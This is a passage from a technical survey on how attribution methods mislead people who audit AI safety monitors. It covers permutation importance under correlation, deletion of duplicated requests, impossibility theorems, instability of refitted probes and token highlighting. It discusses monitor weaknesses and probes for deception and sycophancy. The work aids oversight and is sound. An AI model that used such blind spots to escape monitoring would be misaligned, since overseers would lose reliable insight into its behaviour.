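Each feature ranges uniformly from 0 to 1, and the noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.1. All the features are independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation is either 0 or 0.9. They trained three models on data sets of 2,000 observations: a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. They then ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

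With no correlation, all three models ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear regression's ranking did not change. In a variant of the simulation, more data reduced the inflated importance of x₁ and x₂, but at high correlations some inflation remained even with 5,000 observations.

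A theorem explains why the linear model escapes. When a shuffle replaces x_ij with another conversation's value, a linear prediction changes by the coefficient β_j times the difference between the two values. The other features cancel. For a least-squares regression with squared error as the loss, averaging over all shuffles gives

E[VI_j] = 2β_j² Σ_i (x_ij − x̄_j)²

where x̄_j is the feature's average. The result depends on the coefficient and the spread of the feature but not on any correlation.

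The same algebra applies to the logit of a linear probe. Shuffling coordinate j changes the logit by a mean square of 2w_j² var(x_j), however strange the shuffled activations are. (If the auditor measures accuracy instead, the values of the other features matter again, since they determine how close each conversation was to the threshold.)

A linear probe avoids only the extrapolation bias. In the earlier chemistry example, the probe subtracts x₂, a pure topic feature, from x₁, a mixture of intent and topic. If the topic has a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives importance scores of 10 for x₁ and 8 for x₂. The suppressor variable x₂ therefore looks almost as important as x₁, the only feature that contains intent.

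Even a modest departure from linearity removes the protection. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predicted Boston house prices using a regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling a zoning variable raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. When they restricted the shuffle to realistic values, the variable's importance fell to 0.72. Shapley values had the same problem. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, the Shapley value of the property tax rate was 448, because the calculation used predictions for impossible houses, including a predicted price of about −1,000.

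Attention probes also multiply functions of the activations together, and text classifiers do so repeatedly, so neither is protected in the way a linear probe is. It is hard to predict how much correlated inputs will distort their importance scores. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation, the two correlated features received inflated scores with the forest but not with the neural network. But on the housing data, the forest was the least affected of their three models.

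### Features with many values

Random forest importance scores have another bias, which doesn't require correlated inputs. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 observations with one continuous feature and four categorical ones that had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the features was related to the outcome, but Gini importance, which adds up how much each feature's splits improve the trees, strongly favored the continuous feature and those with many categories. A feature with more possible split points has more chances to produce a good split by luck. Standard forests also sample the training data with replacement, which strengthens the bias toward features with many categories.

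Permutation importance was close to zero on average for all five features, but it varied most for the one with 20 categories, so a single analysis could rank that feature first. When the two-category feature did affect the outcome, changing the outcome's probability from 40% to 60%, the standard forest gave it the highest permutation importance in only 41% of runs, compared with 73% for a forest with unbiased splits and sampling without replacement. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a fast correction for the Gini measure. A linear probe has no splits, so it lacks this bias, but a forest that scored agents' logs could overrate a field such as the tool's name just because the field has hundreds of values.

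### Two copies that hide each other

Shuffling a feature only among inputs that are otherwise similar can reduce extrapolation. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) developed a method for this, called conditional permutation, in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. For each tree, they divide the data into cells at the values where the tree splits the correlated features, then shuffle the feature of interest only within each cell. An ordinary shuffle breaks the feature's links to both the outcome and the other features, so the importance score mixes the two effects. The conditional shuffle roughly preserves the links to the other features. In their simulations, it reduced the overestimation of correlated features but did not eliminate it.

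Conditional permutation also creates the opposite error. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) shows that in a linear model with two correlated features of variance 1, the conditional importance of each is β²(1 − ρ²), where β is the feature's coefficient and ρ is the correlation between the features. As ρ approaches 1, both importances fall to zero because each feature carries nearly the same information as the other.

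The table gives half the mean squared change in an example score, X₁ + X₂ + 0.2X₃, where X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.99 and X₃ is independent of both.

| Procedure | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each feature freely | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Shuffle each feature conditionally | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Shuffle X₁ and X₂ together | 3.98 for the pair | (same pair) | 0.04 |

The conditional scores rank the feature with the smallest coefficient first. If X₁ and X₂ measured how often a user writes "please" and "thank you", an auditor who saw only these scores would conclude that politeness hardly affects the monitor's score, although it determines almost all of it.

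Researchers disagree about which of the two errors is worse. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) criticizes permutation importance because a redundant feature's score need not vanish as the correlation approaches 1. Zhu and Apley consider underestimation just as concerning as extrapolation. Researchers also disagree about what the correct score is. In the ten-feature simulation, Hooker and Mentch judged the models' rankings by the coefficients, which imply an importance of 0.167 for x₁ at any correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues treated the conditional value as the truth, and that value falls to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9.

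Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The larger one describes how the monitor uses the feature, and the smaller one describes how much the feature adds to what the other features already provide. The larger number is the relevant one for an auditor checking whether a monitor relies on something it shouldn't, provided that extrapolation hasn't distorted it.

### Deleting words from a flagged text

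Attributions to words usually rely on deleting or masking the words, which creates unnatural inputs much as shuffling does. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple case. Suppose a classifier has learned to judge the sentiment of single words, and an attribution method replaces the word with a placeholder token called a mask. The classifier's sentiment training included no masks, so its score for the mask depends on things like its random starting weights, and so does every attribution that subtracts that score.

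They also measured how the method of removing tokens affects accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, to classify either the sentiment of movie reviews or the logical relation between two sentences. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five different ways. Each method removed the same tokens, so any differences in accuracy came from how they were removed. Masking the tokens or hiding them from the model's attention lowered accuracy the least. Cutting them out of the text lowered it by up to 4.7 points more in RoBERTa's sentiment classifiers, and replacing them with vectors of zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more in BERT's.

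Hase and colleagues propose including texts with missing tokens in the classifier's training data. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on such texts and reduced its accuracy on intact ones by an average of 0.7 points. A common test of explanations removes the words identified as important and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. For explanations found by random search, the fall was up to 24 points smaller after the new training. Part of the apparent importance of words in an ordinary classifier may therefore be a reaction to missing tokens, although the retrained classifiers may also use the words differently. A developer could train a text-based monitor this way, but an auditor who retrained a deployed monitor would be explaining a different one.

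The problem also affects larger models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that texts with erased, masked or hidden words were often out of distribution for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, Google's open language model. Texts stayed in distribution when another model replaced the words instead.

However, using a language model's guesses as natural-sounding substitutes for a word is a form of conditional sampling, and it understates the importance of predictable words just as conditional permutation does for redundant features. *Double Trouble* (2021) examines a method that uses BERT's guesses. In a sentence about hot air balloons, "hot" and "air" always received attributions near zero because BERT could guess them from the context. Their attributions stayed near zero even after the researchers randomized the classifier's weights.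 Similarly, "agent" in "nerve agent" could receive an attribution near zero whether or not a safety monitor responded to it.

The choice may matter less for conclusions about many texts. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) compares explanations of hate speech classifiers that use masks with ones that use a language model's replacements. The individual values differed, but the overall trends were the same. This is more reassuring for an auditor who averages over many texts than for an overseer who has to explain one flag.

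### A request stated twice

If a user makes the same malware request at the start and end of a conversation, occlusion can give both copies a score of zero, just as it does with two words that are each enough to trigger a flag. Such repetition is probably common in agents' records, because agents often restate a task in their plans and tool calls.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect in question answering. They gave four models six-page inputs that stated the necessary fact in more than one place. When they masked the location that a benchmark listed as the source, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they masked every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, masking one location therefore hid that the answer depended on the fact. These figures come from only 25 to 32 answers per model,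 and none of the models was a safety monitor, but the mechanism is not specific to question answering.

Deleting many random passages at once doesn't fully solve this. Yuan and colleagues also tested ContextCite, which removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the effects. When the input contained a copy, the listed source received about a third of the credit it would have had without one, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together received about the normal amount. A reviewer who saw only the top five passages could easily miss every statement of the request.

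*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers made from language models on 3,279 questions about documents. It compared deleting one passage at a time with a probe that predicts the effect of deletion from the model's attention. Both methods were about equally good at finding the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence when one passage could greatly change the prediction. Deletion did worse on the other questions, including those with duplicate evidence. This doesn't show that the probe is more faithful, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to find evidence for the right answer, whether or not it had influenced the classifier.

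Deletion can also give too much credit to the wrong part of the input. According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), removing the question from a prompt disrupts a model's output regardless of the evidence, so the question can receive most of the credit. A prompted language model used as a monitor has such a question in every input. An auditor should leave the question intact and delete only parts of the conversation under review.

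### What each remedy measures

The remedies for correlated features also change the question that the importance score answers.

| Procedure | Question |
|---|---|
| Free shuffling or deletion | How does the monitor react when this feature changes, even to an unrealistic value? |
| Conditional permutation | How much does the monitor lose without what only this feature provides? |
| Retraining without the feature | How well could a new monitor do without it? |
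| Conditional Shapley values | How much does knowing this feature change the expected score? |
| Removing a group of features | How much does the monitor depend on all of them together? |

Conditional permutation is impractical for activations because it needs conversations that are similar in every other coordinate, and with thousands of coordinates there may be none. Estimating a coordinate's unique part by regression doesn't help if the audit uses fewer conversations than there are coordinates. The other coordinates can then generally reproduce each one perfectly, so no unique part remains and every coordinate gets an importance of zero.

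Retraining avoids unrealistic inputs because each model is tested only on data like its training data. Hooker and Mentch prove that for linear regressions, the resulting scores are approximately proportional to the conditional scores, so two near copies again look unimportant. In data on bicycle rentals, temperature seemed important to a random forest under ordinary shuffling, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. The new forest shows how well the remaining features can predict rentals, but the original may still have relied on temperature. Retraining a monitor may therefore not explain why the deployed one raised a flag.

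Conditional Shapley values replace the missing features with values that are likely given the known ones. Suppose a probe's score is just x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For the input (2, 2), the score is 2. Learning x₂ first raises the expected score from 0 to 1.8, while learning it after x₁ changes nothing. The contribution of x₂ is the average of these two changes, 0.9, and x₁ gets the remaining 1.1, even though the probe doesn't use x₂. Zhu and Apley regard such credit for unused features as a severe drawback. The 0.9 correctly measures how informative x₂ is about the score, but an overseer would probably take it to mean that the probe uses x₂.

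Removing correlated features as a group comes closest to answering what an auditor usually wants to know. Hooker and Mentch call removing pairs together and then retraining the most reliable check they know of for features that hide each other's importance. An auditor of a fixed monitor can skip the retraining, but the monitor then has to do some extrapolation. In text, the copies are hard to find. Yuan and colleagues had a model identify passages that state the same fact and then masked them all, which closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every known copy. Masking every passage that contained the same key words or numbers removed the fact at least as thoroughly, but it covered three times the area, and only 27% of the extra passages were real copies. Even a perfect group score can't show which copy the monitor used, because removing one copy, the other or both gives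 the same results whichever one it used.

Zhu and Apley propose another way to answer the original question without using unrealistic inputs. Their method changes a feature in small steps between values close to those in the data and adds up the effects along a path. In a linear model, this gives β² for a feature of variance 1, however correlated the features are. The method is designed for models with a fixed list of features, so it suits activation coordinates better than words.

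Before adopting any of these remedies, an auditor can check whether ordinary shuffling has produced unrealistic inputs. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) developed a test for random forests. Before training, they add a random feature that is independent of all the others. For each shuffled input, they measure the average distance to the training points that share its leaves. If shuffling a feature produces larger distances than shuffling the random one, the forest is extrapolating. To get a p-value, they randomly swap the two distances within each pair many times and count how often the average difference is at least as extreme as the observed one.

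In a simulation with eight equally weighted features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the test gave the correlated pair p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for the other features was well above 0.5. The test also detected two features that depended on each other without being correlated. In another simulation, ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent features last among the eight, while conditional permutation ranked them first. TRIP correctly identified the six inflated scores.

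TRIP is of limited use for current safety monitors. Probes and language models have no leaves, and the test loses power as the number of features grows, because distances in high dimensions become too similar. Foote and Krizanc found this problem with at most 250 features, about a tenth of the coordinates in a small language model's activation. They recommend first compressing the features into a few interpretable components. The test also detects distance from the training data, not error in the importance scores. Shuffled activations could be far from a linear probe's training data, and the probe's importance scores would still match its weights exactly.

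## What has been proved impossible for feature attributions

Suppressors and correlated inputs cause trouble for particular attribution methods, but two theorems limit how far any method can succeed. The first is about what we can learn from a fixed monitor's attributions about the effect of changing an input. The second is about retraining a monitor whose features are correlated.

### One contribution, three different monitors

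An overseer who reads that a feature contributed +1 to a flag will probably assume that more of this feature would raise the score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many kinds of model, this inference can be no better than a random guess. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are both additive and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the contribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model. The monitor itself can be nonlinear.

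The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take a range of values around its value in the input, and the baseline lies outside the range the overseer is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough that, however the score behaves within that range, the class includes models that match it there and follow any combination of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

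A single feature is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose its value, t, is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Here are three possible monitors.

| Score for t up to 0.5 | Score for t above 0.5 | Contribution at t = 1 | Effect of raising t slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | +1 | Score rises |
| 3t | 2 − t | +1 | Score falls |
| 2t | 1 | +1 | No change |

Each monitor scores 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so additivity forces the contribution to be 1 in every row. The contribution depends only on those two scores, but the overseer wants to know how the monitor behaves near the input. Monitors that behave identically near the input can also have different contributions. If the second monitor scored 5 at the baseline but kept the same scores near t = 1, the contribution would be −4, although the monitor would respond to small changes there as before. Linearity extends the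 argument to inputs with many features, because a feature that doesn't affect the score must get a contribution of zero.

No rule that predicts from the attributions alone whether a monitor's score rises or falls can guarantee better accuracy across all monitors than a weighted coin. Some monitor whose score rises has the same attributions as one whose score falls. So if a rule predicts "falls" at least 70% of the time for every monitor whose score falls, it also predicts "falls" at least 70% of the time for the monitor whose score rises.

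This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prove that attributions are uninformative for the monitors that developers train. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the model's sensitivity to that feature and the direction of its response. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, presumably because they describe the model near the input, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. None of these networks was a safety monitor, but a monitor that reads text is probably closer in complexity to the image classifiers than to the tabular ones.

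### Why a linear probe escapes and a text monitor does not

A linear probe cannot behave like the second monitor in the table, because its score changes at the same rate everywhere. Each coordinate's contribution is w_j(x_j − r_j), where r_j is its baseline value. Unless the coordinate is at its baseline, dividing the contribution by x_j − r_j gives w_j, which determines the exact effect of any change to that coordinate. The sign of the contribution alone doesn't show whether increasing the coordinate would raise or lower the score, because the sign also depends on whether the coordinate is above or below its baseline.

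This exception covers only changes to the activation. The activation depends on the text in a highly nonlinear way, so the same word can raise the score in one sentence and lower it in another. On text, integrated gradients treats each token as a vector of numbers called an embedding, so the features can vary continuously, as the theorem requires. Bilodeau and colleagues add that a similar proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values.

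A monitored model is one function, not a whole class of them, so an overseer who knew enough about its shape could rule out the misleading alternatives. But for a large language model, there is no usable description of how the activation responds to arbitrary edits, and an attribution doesn't provide one.

### Asking the monitor directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. For example, to find out whether a conversation would still have been flagged if the user hadn't claimed to be a nurse, a reviewer can delete the claim, run the monitored model and probe again, and compare the scores. This takes one extra run and doesn't require an attribution.

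Broader questions require more evaluations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, a large effect at one point must extend to nearby points, so random queries will eventually find it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number grows exponentially with how many features vary together. An auditor might run that many evaluations once before deployment, but a reviewer couldn't do so for every flag.

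Direct queries also cover only the cases tested. The nurse experiment doesn't show what would happen if the user had claimed to be a doctor, and its result depends on whether somebody might plausibly write the edited conversation.

### Rankings that cannot survive retraining

Developers retrain monitors regularly, for instance to add new kinds of jailbreak. An auditor might therefore want a ranking of features that describes the monitor in general and not just one version of it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May, show that three reasonable requirements for such a ranking conflict when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated:

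- Faithful: if feature j has a larger attribution than feature k in a model, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

This use of "complete" is unrelated to additivity, which other papers call completeness. Caraker and colleagues also say that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues proves that no attribution method can have both additivity and linearity. This is wrong, because integrated gradients has both.

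The conflict arises whenever equally good models rank the same features differently. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon effect, the statistical term for many different models fitting the same data about equally well. For two features j and k, it means that there is a model f in which j has the larger attribution and a model f′ in which k does. The proof then takes four steps:

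1. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Suppose it is j.
2. A stable ranking must also put j first for f′.
3. A faithful ranking must put k first for f′.
4. The ranking cannot do both, so it cannot meet all three requirements.

If the ranking puts k first instead, the same contradiction arises with f. The proof doesn't rely on correlation or any particular attribution method. It also works for contributions to a single flag, provided that two models disagree about that flag. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, where its only assumption is the Rashomon property.

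We need evidence to tell whether the Rashomon property holds for a given monitor. Caraker and colleagues argue, partly informally, that it does when training is random and treats two correlated features alike. The features must also be about equally useful. In loan data from Lending Club, they found three pairs of correlated features whose ranking never changed, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

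Their numerical bounds are much less secure than the theorem because the bounds rely on additional axioms about how models divide importance between features. For gradient-boosted trees, which add decision trees one after another, these axioms imply that one of two features with correlation ρ gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other. At a correlation of 0.95, this factor is about 10. In their simulations, it was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on the depth of the trees.

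### How often rankings change

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest. Part of that difference comes from the definition, because one unstable pair is enough to make a dataset unstable and datasets with more features have more pairs.

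The share of unstable pairs is more informative. On a breast cancer dataset with 435 feature pairs, 37% of pairs were unstable for boosted trees, or 23% when all the models used the same test data. For small neural networks, 87% were unstable. Explaining one fixed network 20 times with different reference samples made only 11% of pairs unstable, so most of the disagreement came from retraining.

A simulation of loan decisions is closer to the situation of an overseer looking at a single flag. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on applications that included five correlated kinds of income. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection depended on which of the models was used.

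Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to give up completeness. They train at least 25 models, average the attributions, and report a tie when the average difference between two features is too small to distinguish from chance. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced the disagreement about correlated pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%. Features that are almost equally important can require many more models. In the breast cancer data, averages over 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time about how to rank the worst pair. The disagreement fell to 0% with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there was probably just one such average and nothing to compare it with. By their own formula, about 120 models are needed for this pair.

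Attributions averaged over 25 monitors show what such monitors tend to rely on, which is useful for an auditor. They don't explain why the deployed monitor raised a particular flag, because the other 24 had no part in that decision. To explain a single flag, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing the deployed model's own attributions with a warning that they are unstable.

With linear probes, a team can avoid this choice. If 25 probes share a baseline, averaging their contributions gives exactly the contribution of a single probe with their average weights. The team could deploy that probe, and its attributions would be faithful to the deployed monitor and more stable than those of any one of the 25.

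### Two identical coordinates

A linear probe with a duplicated coordinate illustrates the Rashomon property. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the ideal score is x₁ + x₂. The table shows several sets of weights and the results each gives for the input (3, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Weights | Score | Contributions | L1 penalty: sum of absolute weights | L2 penalty: sum of squared weights |
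|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 6 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 6 | 0 and 6 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 3 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | 6 | 9 and −3 | 4 | 10 |

All four probes agree on the score of every input, so no test of accuracy can distinguish them. Each attribution is faithful to its own probe, yet one assigns the score entirely to x₁, another entirely to x₂, a third equally to both, and the fourth to x₁ with x₂ counting against it.

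Without a penalty on large weights, nothing in training favors one row over another. An L2 penalty selects (1, 1), which gives the two features equal weight. An L1 penalty rules out (3, −1) but is the same for the other three, so the choice among them depends on details of the software. The two contributions add up to 6 in every row, which is why Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the total for a group of correlated features.

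Real coordinates are rarely exact copies, and then the sample of training data breaks the tie. In a least-squares regression with n examples, two features of variance 1 and correlation ρ, and noise of variance σ², the variance of the difference between the two estimated weights is at least

2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

With 500 examples and σ = 1, this gives a standard deviation of 0.06 for uncorrelated features, 0.20 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.63 at 0.99. An L2 penalty pulls the weights of near copies together. It may still produce weights of (1.01, 0.99) from one sample and (0.99, 1.01) from another, which reverses the ranking but hardly changes the explanation. An L1 penalty can produce (2, 0) from one sample and (0, 2) from another. Both cases count as one reversed ranking, so an overseer should look at how much the contributions change.

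### More coordinates than examples

Different probe weights can give the same training scores even if no two coordinates are alike. With 64 training examples and 2,048 coordinates, the weights can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing any training score. An L2 penalty again selects one solution, but that solution is a weighted sum of the training activations, so it changes when the training examples do.

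Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is a convex problem with exactly one best solution, so the random seed has no effect if the software runs until it finds that solution. The result still depends on the sample of data, the layer and the strength of the penalty. Caraker and colleagues observed the same thing with boosted trees. When they turned off all random sampling, 50 seeds produced 50 identical rankings, but training on 50 different subsets of the breast cancer data made 45 pairs of features unstable.

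The seed can matter again if developers leave out the penalty. Gradient descent starts from random weights and leaves them unchanged in directions that don't affect any training score. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes without a penalty to detect six kinds of moral content. In an early run without fixed seeds, the average similarity between the six probes' directions appeared to jump between 0.28 and 0.38 as the language model's training progressed. Fixing the seeds removed the jumps. Training an attention probe is not a convex problem even with a penalty, so its seed matters too.

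### How far safety probes change when refitted

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reports the most direct measurement for a safety monitor. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes to detect toxic responses from Gemma-3-1B, a small open language model. All ten used the same layer and logistic regression with an L2 penalty, but each was trained on its own 500 examples from the same source. They then computed the cosine between each pair of weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosines averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33.

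These probes were not simply bad detectors. In a version of the model that Wehner and Fritz had fine-tuned on toxic comments, two further probes trained the same way ranked a toxic response above a non-toxic one about 96% of the time. They regard the low similarity as an advantage, since a set of diverse probes is harder to fool, but it is a serious problem for explanations.

Because Wehner and Fritz rescaled every coordinate to variance 1, the cosine between two probes' weights also measures how well their attributions agree on typical inputs. Let z_j be a rescaled coordinate, measured from its average, and let w_j and v_j be its weights in the two probes. Its contributions to the two probes are w_j z_j and v_j z_j, and their product averages w_j v_j over many inputs. At a cosine of 0.25, the two lists of contributions for the same response would have little in common.

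The scores can agree much better than that. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes for truthfulness with a cosine that takes the covariance Σ of the activations into account:

w·Σv / √((w·Σw)(v·Σv))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. For the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the duplicated example, the ordinary cosine is 0 and the weighted cosine is 1. In the truthfulness data, most of the variation in 8,192 coordinates lay in fewer than 100 directions, so probes could differ in thousands of other directions with almost no effect on their scores. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes worked on other kinds of truthfulness data, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two probes can therefore give very different explanations even when they are nearly interchangeable as monitors.

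Reblitz-Richardson's more reassuring figures probably overstate how closely probes trained on entirely new examples would agree. With 64 examples per probe, refitted directions had an average cosine similarity with the original of 0.74 to 0.80 in early layers and above 0.80 in most later ones. But each refit drew its examples with replacement from the original set, so it included about 63% of the original examples on average.

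Training on more data should make refitted probes agree more closely. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a study of directions that represent visual concepts in image models, found that the variance between refits was roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. Averaging probes should have a similar effect. If each of Wehner and Fritz's probes consists of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to its sample, a cosine of 0.25 between two probes implies a cosine of about 0.89 between two averages of 25 probes. Each average would require 12,500 examples, and a single probe trained on all of them might do just as well.

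A probe's design can change the explanation even when the data stay the same. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes to detect sycophancy, defined here as agreement with a user's false claim. On held-out examples, four of the five ranked a sycophantic reply above a candid one 97.0% to 97.6% of the time. Two of these four read only the activation at the reply's last token, one averaged its scores over all the reply's tokens, and one learned how to weight them. If a dashboard divided the score among token positions, the first two would assign all of it to the last token, while the others would spread it over the reply. Accuracy on these examples gives almost no reason to prefer one of these explanations.

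A probe's exact contributions correctly describe what moved its score, even if they would change greatly after a refit. The instability matters when someone draws a more general conclusion from them, such as that a certain coordinate represents toxicity. A monitoring team can test such a conclusion by training a second probe on separate examples and comparing the two probes' attributions for the same flags. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses a similar check on unregularized least-squares probes and finds that their weights concentrate on low-variance directions whose relation to the target does not hold in a separate sample of prompts.

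## What highlighted words in a flagged text show

People can read words more easily than numbered coordinates, so a monitoring tool may show an overseer the flagged text with its important words in color. The colors can represent different quantities, such as the probe's score at each token, the token's share of the final score, or the weight the probe gives it. Displays of these quantities look alike but can highlight different words.

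### From token scores to a flag

A linear probe can score the activation h_t at every token t, which gives token scores z_t = w·h_t + b. The probe then needs a rule for combining them, known as pooling. McKenzie and colleagues compared six:

- Mean: the average of all the token scores.
- Maximum: the highest token score.
- Last token: the score at the end of the text.
- Rolling window: the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens.
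- Softmax: an average that gives higher-scoring tokens more weight.
- Attention: an average with weights that come from a second learned vector.

The example text has eight tokens with the scores −1, −1, 8, −1, −1, 3, 3 and 3. The table uses a window of three tokens and softmax weights proportional to exp(z_t/5), as in McKenzie and colleagues' probe. A token's contribution is its weight times its score.

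| Pooling | Final score | From the token scoring 8 | From the last three tokens | From the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.63 | 1.00 | 1.13 | −0.50 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Last token | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rolling window | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Softmax | 3.85 | 2.89 | 1.20 | −0.24 |

A map of token scores would look the same for every row, with the third token by far the brightest. That token accounts for the entire score under maximum pooling but for none of it under two other rules. Even under maximum pooling, removing it would lower the score only from 8 to 3, because the next highest token would then determine the score.

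Pooling rules that favor a few high-scoring tokens also cause false alarms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes flagged harmless conversations because they contained technical terms from biology or chemistry. This happened even with probes that average scores over 16 tokens, because training still emphasized the highest-scoring windows. Their alternative averages the eight highest windows and penalizes uneven scores on harmless training examples. It raised the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55%.

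He and colleagues describe this as requiring several pieces of evidence. But the windows overlap, so a single token can be in all eight. It then contributes a sixteenth of its score, the same as it would to one window. The improvement may therefore come more from how the rule changes training than from any strict requirement for separate evidence.

In use, their probe updates a running score at each token, with 10% from the newest window and 90% from the previous score. More than 95% of the weight falls on the latest 40 tokens. The exchanges in their biology and chemistry data average about 3,000 tokens, so an exact breakdown of the score at the moment of a flag would highlight only a short stretch of recent text. A request made 1,000 tokens earlier could affect the score only through the activations of those recent tokens.

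### A token's activation contains the text before it

A language model that reads from left to right computes each activation from the current token and everything before it. The score shown on a word is therefore a score for the text up to and including that word.

Bajwa and Poesio show this with a pair of conversations. The system prompt, which sets the model's role, describes an honest assistant in one and a deceptive assistant in the other. The user asks for a fact, and the assistant begins to state that astronomers reclassified Pluto. The probe scores only the seven tokens of this unfinished answer, which are identical in both conversations. Any difference in their colors must come from the system prompt, which the map leaves uncolored. If "Pluto" were bright in the deceptive version, that would give an overseer no reason to think the word, or even the statement, was deceptive.

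The effect is strong enough for a probe to classify whole conversations. In one scenario from another of their test sets, AI Liar, a salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The system prompt determines whether this is true, but the answer is worded the same either way. A logistic probe that averaged over the answer's tokens ranked a deceptive example above an honest one 97% of the time. When the honest and deceptive answers were worded differently, as in a set of role-playing scenarios, the figure was only 71%.

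These results don't establish that the activations contain an intention to deceive. In the Pluto pair, the activations could just reflect the word "deceptive" in the system prompt. Either way, the map shows where the probe detected the information, which can be far from where it entered the text.

In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at a word cannot reflect the words after it. In "how to kill a Python process", the activation at "kill" contains no information about "a Python process", so a probe may highlight "kill" brightly and the following words much less, even though the full request is harmless. Text classifiers that read in both directions don't have this limitation.

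Some maps also score every token with a probe that was trained only on the last one. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions to activations at the last token, then tried scoring every token and keeping the maximum. This was worse in all six comparisons, and for truthfulness it lowered the chance of correctly ranking a true and a false statement by up to 10 percentage points. The scores that such a map shows at other positions are therefore of doubtful meaning.

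A probe's success at a particular word doesn't mean that the word matters. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compares probes that read different tokens of a response. Probes that read a randomly chosen token held up about as well on new kinds of data as those that read the final one, and averaging over the response worked best. This suggests that the relevant information is often spread across the response, including at words unrelated to it.

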